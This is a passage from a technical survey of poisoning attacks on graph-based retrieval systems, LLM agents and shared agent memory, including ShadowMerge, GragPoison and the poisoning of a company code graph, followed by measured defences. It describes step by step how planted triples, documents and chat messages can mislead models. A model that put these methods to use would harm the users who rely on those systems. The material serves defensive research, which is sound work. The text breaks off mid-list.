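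The tests in *KEPo* show how hard it is to compare attacks by different researchers. *KEPo* gives PoisonedRAG five planted texts per target and every other method one. This includes GragPoison, which by default uses three versions of its false statement and five supporting texts for each relation. If GragPoison was limited to a single short text, the comparison left out most of what makes it work. To save money, *KEPo* also replaces Microsoft's GraphRAG with a simplified version, Nano-GraphRAG. For broad questions, Nano-GraphRAG selects the top-ranked summaries, while the original processes the summaries in batches and combines the results.

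Building regulations are a natural target for false updates because real amendments appear regularly. He planted invented amendment notices for three rules. One notice lowered the required height of guarding at a roof edge from 1,100 to 1,000 millimetres. He then asked about each rule three times on each of two indexes. All 18 answers cited the planted notice, gave the false value and said it had replaced the original.

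By the strict scoring rule, none of these attacks succeeded, because the answers still mentioned the correct value as the old requirement. All six answers about roof guarding counted as correct, though someone who followed them would have built the barrier too low. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and He chose them as illustrations, but they show that a measure that only looks for values can miss the attack completely, and the same would be true of Hit.

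### Changing what the extractor reads

The attacks so far add new documents without changing existing ones. An attacker who can edit existing text can also distort the graph by changing the wording, since a language model builds the graph from the exact words. Wen, Chen and colleagues describe two such attacks in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025). One aims to change the answers to chosen questions, and the other aims to damage the graph as a whole.

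The second attack needn't state any false fact. A text can remain readable for people and still lead the extractor to attach a relation to the wrong entity or miss it altogether. To measure the damage, *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* compares the links in the clean graph, E, with those in the graph built from the altered text, E′, using the Jaccard similarity

J = |E ∩ E′| / |E ∪ E′|.

The score is 1 if the two graphs have identical links and 0 if they share none. On LightRAG it fell as low as 0.0789. If both graphs had the same number of links, only about 15% of the original links survived.

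That figure needs a baseline, because a language model rarely extracts the same graph twice from the same text. It might write "butterfly" the first time and "butterflies" the second, and every link to that node would then count as changed. The attack's damage is the difference between that figure and the similarity of two graphs built from the same unaltered text. The effect on answers is a better measure of harm, and *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* also evaluates the loss of accuracy in GraphRAG and LightRAG.

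This attack has no close equivalent in a curated graph. Rewording a sentence can't distort Wikidata's link between a film and its director, because the link doesn't depend on a sentence. The nearest equivalent would be deleting or redirecting links, which requires write access. BadGraph, an attack that Yan, Xu and Li presented at the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, also targets the graph's structure and, according to He, isolates an entity's neighbourhood.

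### Success rates that measure different things

PoisonedRAG's success rate on LightRAG was between 56.8% and 63.2% in *GraphRAG under Fire* and 24.2% in the thesis, with five planted texts per question in both. Most of this gap seems to come from the scoring. *GraphRAG under Fire* counts every wrong answer as a success, while the thesis counts only answers that give the attacker's value. Counting every answer in the thesis that lacks the correct value raises its rate to 61.1%, almost the same as in the other study. The agreement may be partly luck, since the questions and models differ, but the scoring rule alone can more than double the rate calculated from the same answers.

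Scoring explains less of the difference for GragPoison. Its success rate on LightRAG was between 76.8% and 94.7% in the tests by Liang and colleagues, where the attacker apparently knew which relations each question used. The version in the thesis removed the correct value from 51.3% of answers. The missing claim of recency could account for a good part of the remaining difference, and so could the size of the graph. Planted relations made up at most 22% of the graph in the thesis, but perhaps more than half in the earlier tests.

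Even a precise definition of success can be hard to apply to long answers. In a sample answer about medication, the attacked system first lists drugs for Cushing's syndrome, which the planted text had promoted, and then drugs for polycystic ovary syndrome, the condition the original answer was based on. Liang and colleagues present this as a disturbed response, although it still contains part of the correct information. As with the Michelle Bachelet question, whether the attack counts as a success depends on the measure used.

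Zhao and colleagues' results don't show whether inserting triples is more or less effective than planting documents, because their systems, questions and models all differ from those in the document studies. To find out, someone would have to introduce the same false claims into the same system by both methods.

A budget in passages can't be converted into a budget in triples either. Five passages might contain 150 tokens or several hundred words, and the extractor may turn them into dozens of relations or miss the important one. A budget in triples fixes exactly what enters the graph but doesn't measure the effort of getting it there.

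### Access, reach and traces

A planted document can't affect a text-built graph until the system processes it, and GraphRAG has to rebuild its whole index when the documents change, according to Liang and colleagues. The defender faces the same delay, because deleting the document doesn't remove the relations and descriptions the system has already derived from it. By contrast, a false triple in a live graph takes effect at once and stops affecting later queries as soon as someone deletes it.

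How many questions one insertion affects is also uncertain for all three routes. GragPoison's figures cover only the target questions that share a relation, and Zhao and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the graph. He looked for side effects of the text attack on 150 untargeted questions. Accuracy on them was four percentage points lower than without the attack, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

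| | False passages, no graph | False documents behind a text-built graph | False triples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | Permission to add documents | Permission to add documents before indexing, or to edit existing ones | Write access to the graph or to a source that feeds it |
| Unit of budget | Passages or tokens per question | Passages or tokens per question or per relation | Triples per question |
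| What gets the false claim retrieved | Similarity to the question, often because the passage repeats it | Successful extraction, a description similar to the question and, in GraphRAG, many links; the original text may also be retrieved | A place on a path from the topic entity, with relations that the system expects |
| Questions reached by one insertion | Usually one | One with PoisonedRAG, two to three on average with GragPoison | Potentially every question whose path uses the link; not measured in a shared graph |
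| Trace | A document that may contain the target question | The document, plus relations and merged descriptions that may not identify it as their source | A short entry with no supporting text, and an edit record if the graph keeps one |

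## Agents that query a graph as a tool or keep one as memory

In the systems that Zhao and colleagues attacked, a retriever searched the graph before the model wrote its final answer. In an agent, the model instead decides what to look up, reads the result and then decides what to look up next. It can therefore check a doubtful fact, but a false triple found early can also determine where it looks afterwards.

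### One false triple in a step-by-step search

Take an invented question: which river flows through the birthplace of the founder of Orsel Clockworks? The graph contains the correct path:

Orsel Clockworks → founder → Mara Tveit → birthplace → Brenmark → river → Sill

An attacker adds one triple, (Orsel Clockworks, founder, Emil Dorn). Dorn is already in the graph, which correctly records that he was born in Castrel, on the river Vane. An agent that follows one path at a time might then proceed like this:

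1. It looks up the founder of Orsel Clockworks, gets both names and picks Dorn.
2. It looks up Dorn's birthplace and gets Castrel, which is true.
3. It looks up the river in Castrel and gets the Vane, which is also true.
4. To be safe, it looks up which companies Dorn founded. The graph returns Orsel Clockworks.
5. It answers "the Vane".

The check in step 4 reads the same false triple in reverse, so it adds no independent confirmation. Looking up Tveit would have exposed the conflict, and a source outside the graph might have resolved it. RoG would have given the model both complete paths, whereas this agent never retrieves the Sill.

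Think-on-Graph keeps three paths at a time, so it could follow both founders. An attacker would need at least three false candidates that the model ranks higher to push out the true founder. Zhao and colleagues' attack has five target answers per question, which would be enough. A false path can also end the search early if the model judges it enough to answer the question.

On the other hand, a model that knows that Tveit founded the company can drop Dorn in the first round.

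### Does searching again help?

Most of the evidence on repeated searching comes from text. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten agents recommend products from a collection of 72,039 real web pages, to which they added 770 pages promoting invented brands. Agents that searched in several steps resisted the invented brands better than models that received all the evidence at once, but they weren't consistently better at recognising the false evidence. A prompt urging caution made the agents check more often, but checking rarely led an agent to reject an invented brand it had already accepted.

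*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG's planted passages on agents built with four open models. The attacker's answer appeared in at most 10% of responses. This low rate makes the agents look safer than they were, because the attacker's answer was a harmful response unrelated to the question, which a model is likely to leave out. With Llama 3.3 70B, the passages still reduced the share of HotpotQA responses that contained the correct answer from 75% to 56%.

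KidnapRAG plants a series of documents, each of which leads the agent to search for the next. The attacker's answer appeared in 23% to 78% of responses. Some of the documents contain instructions, so the attack is partly prompt injection, but it shows that an early search result can redirect later searches.

In one test, repeated searching apparently made an attack more effective. *ADMIT* (2025) describes an attack on a fact-checking agent that wrote its own queries. The attack succeeded on 88% to 94% of claims. On three of four datasets, this was a higher rate than against a system that searched only once. Each search returned five passages, and the attacker had planted five for each claim, so false evidence could fill the results every time.

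These studies differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that searching again helps mainly when it leads to evidence the attacker doesn't control. Even then, the agent has to notice the problem, and *AgentPerturb* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, found that they often passed on altered information without noticing the changes.

### Think-on-Graph and similar systems

No one appears to have published a test of poisoned triples on Think-on-Graph or a similar traversal system. *Think-on-Graph 2.0* (2024) reports that with links missing, performance fell moderately when the graph was 50% complete and sharply at 30%. Poisoning is a different problem because a false link may lead the model to judge that it has enough evidence, whereas a missing link leaves it short.

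Dell'Oro's tests with Think-on-Graph come closer, but the altered graphs no longer contained the correct answers. Lyu and colleagues used a hidden instruction rather than a false fact.

The best evidence on how agents follow false links comes from *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), in which agents reviewed the literature on a topic by searching a graph of 9,878 real scientific papers and following their references. The researchers inserted fake papers that cite one another in a loop and allowed each agent ten tool calls. The table shows the results for five models from late 2025 and 2026. The last column comes from a separate test in which half of the retrieved text was false.

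| Model | Runs in which the agent visited a fake paper | Share of visits that went to fake papers | Wrong verdicts with false text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 19.4% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.0% | 18.6% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.9% | 31.8% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.0% | 56.9% | 46.5% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false text and avoiding false links are independent abilities. The results from these five models support that only weakly, because the two models that did best on one test also did best on the other. The better evidence comes from older models, for which a classifier trained to predict failures on one test did barely better than chance on the other.

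The study shows that agents readily follow false links, but visiting a fake paper is not the same as giving a wrong answer, and the loops were meant to waste the agents' steps. Agents were especially likely to follow links to nodes that looked credible. The older models visited convincing fakes in 55% of runs and obvious ones in 26%. Zhao and colleagues' attack uses only entities already in the graph, so the nodes themselves would not look fake.

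Poisoned triples would therefore probably mislead Think-on-Graph on at least some questions, mostly those whose answers the model doesn't know. The existing results don't show how often. To find out, someone could run Zhao and colleagues' attack on Think-on-Graph, place the false link at different hops, and record after each round whether the true path was still among the three paths.

### False functions in a company's code graph

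Some companies keep a graph of their own software, which AI agents consult when they write or review code. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on one such graph in production use. The graph has about 42 million nodes. It records, among other things, which functions call which others and which packages each project needs. Agents query it through the Model Context Protocol.

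The attack requires write access, but in this deployment every authenticated user had it. The agents' tools connected through a shared database session, which did not enforce per-user permissions. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues used this route for the first five of their six attacks, adding 19 nodes and later removing them.

| What they falsified | Change to the graph | What an agent concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
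| A newer version of a package, and a successor to it | 3 new nodes | The fake version is the latest |
| A chain of required packages | 3 new nodes | A malicious library is a legitimate requirement |
| A safety check on user input | 3 new nodes | The code is protected |
| The destination of security logs | 4 new nodes | Someone is monitoring security events |
| Examples of insecure code | 6 new nodes | This is the established way to write it |
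| The review record of an existing function | 1 altered node | Someone has fixed the vulnerability |

The third attack concerns SQL injection, in which text that a user types runs as a database command. Before the attack, an agent found no entry for the function in question and said that it could not confirm any protection. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues then added a chain to the graph in which one function receives the user's text, a second cleans it and a third passes it to the database. The second function did not exist in the real code, but the agent found the chain and concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated".

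In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a tool for querying the graph and were asked whether the function was protected, yes or no. Each model had 30 runs, and the models accepted the false chain in all 269 valid runs. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers also contained caveats, and its rate was 80% if those don't count as acceptances. The fake package version fooled all nine models in all 270 runs.

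These rates are much higher than in single-pass retrieval, where SubgraphRAG gave a target answer on about half of the CWQ questions for which it had retrieved a false triple. The difference probably has little to do with the agents' ability to search. The tool in the main experiment ignored the model's query and returned the same three functions every time, so a second query could not have returned anything new. Repeating the experiment with a live database gave the same rates, but that database apparently contained nothing that contradicted the false chain either.

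More likely, the models accepted the chain because they could not have learned about these functions elsewhere and the graph contained no competing answer. The same was true of the invented medical facts in Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's test. "Yes" was also the right conclusion from the data the models received, so the experiment measures how much they rely on the graph, not how well they tell true entries from false ones.

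### When the models did not accept the false facts

None of the three models in this test accepted the fake chain when a function had a name like "hack_sanitize_v2". They accepted it in 15% to 32% of runs when the name was sensible but there was a warning sign, such as the wrong file extension, and in every run when the names were correct and there was a reference to a security standard. The acceptance rate for the examples of insecure code was only 0% to 20%, because the models recognised bad practice whatever the graph contained.

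The question and the available tools mattered too. The table shows how often three models accepted the false chain under different conditions.

| Model | Yes-or-no question, facts from the tool | Open-ended question, facts from the tool | Second tool that contradicts the graph | Yes-or-no question, facts pasted as text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 3.3% | 0% | 96.7% |
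| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 6.9% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 55.2% | 0% | 0% |

The open-ended prompt asked for an analysis of the function's security. The models mostly hedged in response, so the lower rates don't mean that they detected the fake. In the main experiment, no answer rejected the false chain or asked for more evidence. Canedo similarly notes that models given the wrong triples show no sign of a problem.

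The second tool searched the source code and reported that the cleaning function did not exist. Most answers then pointed out the contradiction or rejected the graph's version. This is the clearest evidence that an agent can benefit from checking a second source, though each model had only eight to ten valid runs and the contradiction was unusually clear.

A lack of confirming evidence helped much less. In a separate demonstration, an agent searched the company's work records and found no trace of the cleaning function, but it kept its conclusion, noting that such records don't cover every change.

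### Does delivery through a tool make facts more convincing?

The last column of the table suggests that some models are more likely to accept facts from a tool than the same facts pasted into a prompt. GPT-5.1 showed the same contrast, accepting the chain in all 30 runs with the tool and in none with pasted text. GPT-4o accepted it every time in both cases. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues conclude that tests with pasted text can miss a vulnerability that appears when the model works as an agent.

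That is a good reason to test a system in the form people will use. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because the prompts also differed in wording and format, and small changes in wording could matter just as much. In another test with pasted text, GPT-5.1 accepted the chain in every run when the function names began with "SecurityTest_V2_", a label the researchers used for cleanup, and in no runs when the names looked realistic. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues describe the label as a minor cue for scepticism, but in their results trust was, if anything, higher with it.

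A more controlled experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied four features of the delivery in 16 combinations, with ten runs each. Claude accepted the chain every time it arrived in the user's message or as JSON. Delivery through a tool lowered acceptance only when the tool returned plain text, in one case to 40%.

### False relations in an agent's memory

An agent can also build its own graph from past conversations to remember preferences, facts and working practices. If several people share this memory, one person's remark can affect the answers others receive. Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed in *ShadowMerge* that an attacker can exploit this with an ordinary message, without access to the graph.

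Suppose an office assistant has stored the triple (Alder Supplies, payment period, 30 days). Someone then mentions that invoices from Alder are due within seven days. The memory system matches "Alder" to the existing entry for Alder Supplies and "due within" to the existing relation "payment period", so the graph now also contains (Alder Supplies, payment period, 7 days). When a colleague later asks when to pay Alder, the system can retrieve both triples, and the model has to choose between them.

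In general terms, the true triple is (a, r⁺, v⁺) and the false one is (a, r⁻, v⁻), where

r⁻ ∈ C\_a(r⁺) and v⁻ ≠ v⁺.

C\_a(r⁺) is the set of relations that the memory treats as equivalent to r⁺ around entity a. The false triple only needs to end up in the same place as the true one; it doesn't have to replace it.

An attacker without access to the graph has to predict what the memory system will do with a sentence. The attacker first selects an entity that later questions are likely to mention, then looks for a relation and a false value that the system can be expected to store beside the true fact, and words the claim as a normal message. At each step, the attacker uses public data and models in place of the hidden memory. Preparing one message cost about half a US cent in model fees.

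The attacker must know roughly what another user will ask, and what the correct answer is. The memory must also be shared, since otherwise attackers would mislead only themselves.

### How often the false memory changed an answer

Luo, Kang and colleagues tested the attack on Mem0, a widely used memory system. GPT-5.5 both extracted the relations and answered the questions. In each of 113 separate experiments, the memory first received 20 unrelated messages and one true message about the target entity, then the attacker's message. The agent then answered five questions related to that entity and ten unrelated ones.

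For comparison, they tried a plain false statement and adapted versions of two earlier attacks: MINJA, which targets memories stored as text, and GragPoison. The table shows the share of the 565 target questions on which the agent gave the attacker's answer or took the attacker's action.

| Attack | Medical questions | Shopping advice | Use of office and system tools | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
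| Plain false statement | 35.0% | 44.1% | 7.6% | 28.9% |
| MINJA, adapted | 15.5% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 29.3% |
| GragPoison, adapted | 13.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| ShadowMerge | 94.5% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |

Accuracy on the unrelated questions was 97.3%, compared with 98.4% without an attack.

There is no success rate for an unattacked memory, so some of the wrong answers could be ordinary mistakes. Such mistakes can't explain much of the results on the medical and tool tasks, where at least one of the weaker attacks scored 13% or less. The comparison with GragPoison is less fair, because it normally plants whole documents and here could plant only four short messages.

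ShadowMerge did better than GragPoison because the system retrieved its false relation more often and the agent was more likely to follow it. The relation entered the graph next to the target entity in 95.8% of cases, and the system retrieved it in 94.8%. The agent then followed it almost every time. The system retrieved GragPoison's false relation in only 57.9% of cases, and the agent followed it in about three quarters of those. When retrieved, ShadowMerge's relation was the top result 91.6% of the time, compared with 26.2% for GragPoison's.

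An adoption rate of about 99% is surprising if the prompt also contained the true relation. Luo, Kang and colleagues don't report how often it did, or how high the true relation ranked. The false message always came after the true one, which might have made it look like an update. The agent also had instructions to use relevant memories, and the researchers switched off the text memory that might have supplied the original wording.

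Each part of the method seems to matter. In a smaller test with 30 target entities, simplifying the choice of entity, the choice of relation or the wording cut the success rate from 91.3% to between 54% and 57%. Changing the models made less difference. With DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the rate was 96.7% when it answered the questions and 86.0% when it extracted the relations. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 95.3% and 96.0%. On Graphiti, another memory system, the attack succeeded on 80% of the questions about tool use, compared with 92% on Mem0.

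All these memories were small. Doubling the number of unrelated messages to 40 left the success rate at 90.0%, but an assistant that a whole department has used for months would hold far more, including many true statements about the same entity. The experiments also planted only one false relation at a time. Luo, Kang and colleagues leave chains of false relations to future work, so it is unknown whether an attacker could build a longer false path one message at a time.

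## Detecting false triples and limiting their effect

Tran and colleagues sort the defences of ordinary retrieval systems by the stage at which they act, starting with retrieval. A knowledge graph stores facts in a fixed format that a program can read, so triples can also be checked before retrieval, when they enter the graph and while they are stored.

### Rules for accepting new triples

The cheapest checks use the graph's own vocabulary. A type rule specifies which kinds of entity a relation may connect, and a single-value rule allows an entity only one value for a relation. For a graph with triples T, a new triple (h, r, t) passes both if

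type(h) ∈ Dom(r), type(t) ∈ Ran(r) and, for a single-valued r, no (h, r, t′) with t′ ≠ t is in T.

Dom(r) and Ran(r) are the types that r accepts as head and tail. Suppose that the graph already holds the true facts from earlier examples and someone proposes five false ones:

| False triple | Type rule | Single-value rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1946 World Series, championships, Mississippi River) | Rejects it, because a river isn't a team | Not needed |
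| (1946 World Series, championships, Boston Red Sox) | Passes | Flags it, because the Cardinals already have the title |
| (St. Louis Cardinals, arena, Fenway Park) | Passes | Passes, because a team can have several arenas |
| (Chile, official language, Dutch) | Passes | Passes, because a country can have several |
| (Manchester in Massachusetts, contained by, England) | Passes | Passes, because a town lies in several larger areas |

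The type rule would stop many of the random bridges in the attack by Zhao and colleagues. It would miss most of the other triples, because they use target answers of the right type and relations already in the graph. Nobody seems to have measured what share would get past the rule.

The single-value rule works only if the graph already contains the true value. In an incomplete graph, the false value can arrive first, and the rule then blocks the correction. When the rule does find a conflict, someone still has to decide which value to keep. One proposed protocol decides by timestamp and confidence. Preferring the newer fact would help an attacker who presents the false one as an update, and that tactic was the most effective part of GragPoison's cover story.

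If every triple must have a source, it can be checked against that source. As *TRIAGE* (2026) points out, a model that extracts triples can also record the passage behind each one. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), two open models compared each triple with its textbook source, and a triple stayed only if both accepted it, which removed 1,843 of 8,000 triples. *GraphMERT* (2025) separately checks whether each triple is well formed, since an extractor can turn a true sentence into a malformed triple.

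These checks catch extraction errors, but they miss a false triple from a planted document because the document does support it. Requiring a source therefore helps only if someone controls who can add sources. Direct edits to the graph need similar control. In the code graph that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attacked, every authenticated user could write, so giving most users read-only access would have closed that route with little downside. An open graph like Wikidata can't restrict editing this way without ceasing to be open.

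### Scoring the triples already in the graph

*Less is More* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DEG-RAG, a method for cleaning up graphs built from text. It merges nodes that seem to represent the same entity, such as "LLMs" and "Large Language Models". A language model, Qwen3-235B, also scores each triple for reliability, and DEG-RAG deletes those scoring below 0.2.

To test the method, they had four graph systems answer questions with the original and the cleaned graph, and a language model chose the better answer in each pair. For overall quality, the cleaned graph won between 50.0% and 58.4% of the comparisons, depending on the system and the subject. This modest improvement is little evidence that the method handles false triples well, because leaving out the merging step hurt the results more than leaving out the scoring, and the judge rated qualities such as comprehensiveness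 and diversity rather than correctness.

The method targets extraction errors, and the tests did not include an attacker. Merging could even help an attacker, because a planted entity that resembles a real one might end up on the same node.

The scoring model sees only the two entities and the relation. It would probably reject Fenway Park as the Cardinals' stadium, which any large model knows to be wrong. It has no such basis for judging whether Alder Supplies, the invented supplier from the memory example, wants payment in seven days or 30. If the model doesn't know a fact and the attacker picks a plausible value, the true and false triples get similar scores. For any threshold δ,

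P(s < δ | false) ≈ P(s < δ | true),

so a threshold strict enough to delete half of the false triples also deletes about half of the true ones.

*CREATE* (2026) reports that the model gpt-oss-120b wrongly classified a public fact, a link between the musicians Rick McPhail and Thees Uhlmann, as invented because it had no information about a musician called Rick McPhail. A comparison with 346 hand-labelled triples showed that little-known entities were one of the most common causes of error.

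Searching the web can help a model detect false triples about public facts if it searches well. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their own queries and classified 1.7% and 1.4% of triples as false. Llama 4 Scout, which used fixed query templates, classified 19.9% as false. Human annotators judged only 1% to 2% to be false, so deleting every triple that Llama 4 Scout rejected would probably have removed mostly true ones. Web searches can't confirm a private company's payment terms, however, and even for public facts, an attacker can publish pages that support a false triple.

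Defenders can search for unusual patterns of links without knowing the facts, but this method found few of the false triples in tests by Wang and colleagues. Searching for unusual wording hasn't worked much better. Liang and colleagues tried to identify GragPoison's planted text by its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. When GPT-4o wrote the planted text, the detector scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a Llama model wrote it, the detector scored 0.68, but to catch 80% of the planted text it also flagged 60% of the clean text.

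The attack in *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) tampers with structures that a graph system computes, such as summaries, links and numerical scores. Perplexity filtering missed at least 99.5% of the changes because the summaries were fluent and the new links connected plausible pairs of entities. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* reports that changing less than 0.05% of the text in source documents cut accuracy from 95% to 50% and evaded existing defences.

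### Filtering evidence by its source

The origin of a false fact might expose it even when its content does not. In the thesis on building regulations, He tested three layers of defence, separately and in every combination, against the version of GragPoison described earlier.

The retrieval layer uses a list of approved documents, each with a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It ranks passages from approved documents higher and all others so low that they don't reach the prompt. On the attacked questions, this cut the share of answers that gave the attacker's value instead of the correct one from 15.7% to 2.3%. Fully correct answers rose from 42.1% to 85.6%, and the system refused no questions.

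The filter doesn't check whether a passage is true, so it should exclude genuine new documents along with fake ones. To test this, He indexed a real 2026 amendment and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 17 with it indexed but not on the approved list, and 16 with it on the list.

The filter seems to do no harm here only because the amendment's wording still reached the prompt through LightRAG's descriptions of entities and relations, as some of the planted claims did. He recommends approving documents before the system builds the graph from them. This should prevent such leaks, but a genuine amendment would then have no effect until someone approved it.

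The filter's design also affects accuracy on an index without planted documents. One version left accuracy unchanged, while another that used a different search path to identify outliers lowered it by 32 percentage points.

A second layer compared numbers in the retrieved relations with a table of 145 trusted values and removed any relation that contradicted the table. It had no measurable effect. The table covered only about half the questions, the attack made false claims about where a rule applies rather than about numbers, and the planted passages still reached the model.

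Liang and colleagues left the planted text in place and added a trust score to every entry in the document collection, 5/5 for clean sources and 3/5 for questionable ones. GragPoison's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7%, by far the largest effect of any defence they tried. But the scores were correct by design. An attacker who got a false claim into a trusted source would benefit from the higher score, and the researchers didn't test this.

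### Limiting whose links affect the search

Checking the source of each retrieved fact doesn't show why the system selected it. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines memories that several people or agents share. The attacker adds links that change which genuine records the system retrieves, without adding any false records. Every record then passes a source check, but the selection can still lead to a wrong answer.

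One of the systems they attack, HippoRAG2, ranks records by simulating a random walk. The walk begins at the entities in the question, follows links, and returns to the start with probability α at each step. The records with the highest share of visits, π, go to the model. If an attacker links the starting entities s to a record w, with weight W for each link, the score of w rises by roughly

κ = (1 − α) Σ\_s π(s) · W / (W + str(s)),

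where str(s) is the total weight of the links that s already has. The record enters the selection if π(w) + κ exceeds the lowest score among the selected records. In one example, the wrong record needed another 0.00076 and five links added 0.00079, so it took fifth place out of five. On the graphs they tested, six links changed the selection for 32% to 50% of questions.

Fei and colleagues propose an own-records rule. When the system searches for one user, it counts another writer's link only if the link connects to one of that writer's own records. They compared the rule with other defences on long conversations between two people, where answering more than half of the questions required something the other person had said.

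| Defence | Needed records retrieved, no attack | Questions with a correct record retrieved, worst of six attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.5% | 47.2% |
| Block everything the other person writes | 21.5% | 31.7% |
| Ignore all of the other person's links | 33.1% | 47.8% |
| Drop records within two links of a suspect link | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Own-records rule | 39.6% | 58.6% |

Removing everything near a suspect link did far more damage than the attack. The attacker's links start at the entities in the question, so removing everything nearby also removes the correct records.

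Graphiti marks a fact as expired when a later message contradicts it. In a test related to this attack, which doesn't itself use false triples, a single false message from the other person expired the true fact in 158 of 187 cases. An agent that searched only current facts then got 64% of its previously correct answers wrong, even with a filter that removed everything the other person had contributed. When the system ignored expiries that the other person had caused, only one answer got worse.

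Fei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the rule. The best remaining strategy was to attach many new records to the entities in the question, which draws the walk away from the correct records. On at most 9.5% of questions, adding up to 1,024 records pushed the correct record out of the selection without getting any of the attacker's records into it.

The rule doesn't stop a poisoned triple that the model reads directly, because that triple is the attacker's own record. It also needs a check on who wrote the retrieved facts. The rule's guarantee applies to each writer separately, so someone with many accounts could have more influence than the guarantee suggests.

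### Having the model compare candidate answers

XoT, which Zhao, Zhu and colleagues introduced with ConflictQA, changes only the prompts. The model first lists every answer that any of the evidence supports, with a short explanation for each, without judging the answers or mentioning their sources. It then compares the explanations and chooses an answer.

On questions that either source alone could answer, XoT raised GPT-4o's F1 from 54.39 to 63.31 when the triples were false, but lowered it from 70.43 to 63.68 when the text was false. The table shows the change in F1 points for all six models with published results.

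| Model | Either source enough: false triples | Either source enough: false text | Both needed: false triples | Both needed: false text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | +24.2 | −20.9 | +18.8 | −7.7 |
| Open-Mistral-7B | +7.2 | −19.1 | +24.5 | −0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +5.4 | +0.9 | +12.1 | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o | +8.9 | −6.8 | +10.0 | +5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | +4.7 | −3.4 | +2.2 | +5.5 |
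| o3-mini (reasoning) | +6.4 | −8.8 | +7.2 | +2.2 |

In the tests where either source was enough, XoT mostly removed the models' preference for triples without making them better at identifying the true claim. GPT-4o scored almost the same whichever source was false, as did DeepSeek (59.3 in both cases) and o3-mini (57.4 and 57.8). Averaged over the two cases, GPT-4o gained only about one point. This makes sense because the explanations leave out where each claim came from and add no new evidence about which one is true.

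The results are better when the question needs both sources, with four of the six models improving in both cases. XoT is therefore worth trying in a system that combines a graph with text, especially if outsiders can edit the graph more easily than the documents. The published results cover only conflicting evidence, so any drawbacks on ordinary questions are unknown. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who planted matching claims in both sources.

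### Rewording questions and checking answers

PoisonedRAG copies the target question into its passages, so rewording the question might keep them from being retrieved. Rewording did little against the newer attacks. Liang and colleagues found that it lowered GragPoison's success rate by at most 2.9 percentage points, because a reworded question still refers to the same entities and relations. Allowing the model to use its own knowledge lowered the rate by 0.9 to 5.8 points, with the largest effect on medical questions.

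They also generated three answers to each question and checked whether the reasoning agreed. This prevented roughly 10% of attacks on the geography and medical questions but was ineffective on the cyber-security ones. The check misses a false fact that the model accepts every time, because the reasoning is then consistent.

KEPo, the attack that presents a false fact as the latest in a series of changes, was just as resistant to defences. On questions about stories, it succeeded 41.6% of the time with no defence and 41.0% to 41.5% of the time with each of three defences. Two of these defences look for planted instructions or try to override them, so they were unlikely to affect an attack that relies on false facts.

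The third layer of He's system checks the finished answer. A small language model compares each sentence with the evidence it cites. If the evidence doesn't clearly support the sentence, the system withholds the answer and tells the user to consult the original text. The table shows the results in percent, with refusals counted as wrong.

| Defence | Attacker's value replaced the correct one | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions correct | Other questions correct |
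| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.7 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 89.7 |
| Approved documents only | 2.3 | 0.0 | 85.6 | 92.3 |
| Table of trusted values | 16.7 | 0.0 | 44.9 | 87.2 |
| Citation check | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Approved documents and citation check | 0.0 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 32.1 |

With the defence in the last row, no attack succeeded, but the system answered fewer than one in five attacked questions correctly, less than half as many as with no defence. In these tests, the citation check never found that a sentence contradicted its evidence. It withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm them, including answers to questions that weren't attacked. A stricter or more capable checker wouldn't solve the problem of planted passages, because they fully support the false answers that cite them.

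He also used knowledge of the defences to design one attack against each layer. None did better than the ordinary attack, and with all three layers on, no planted passage reached the model. This is limited evidence that the defences work, because the attacker wrote each passage once and couldn't revise it after seeing how the defence responded. None of the attacks targeted the graph descriptions, which no layer checked. Liang and colleagues and the KEPo researchers used their existing attacks without adapting them to the defences, so their tests could show that a defence fails but not that it works.

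### What a fair test would measure

A fair test of a deployed system would use a copy of the whole graph with its normal entry rules and leave the true facts in place. It would state how many triples or documents the attacker may add, by what route, and how many questions they target. Without that budget, a low success rate may only mean that the attacker had little to work with. The test would then report the following:

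- Retrieval is the share of attacked questions for which the false claim reaches the prompt, whether as a triple, a passage or part of a summary.
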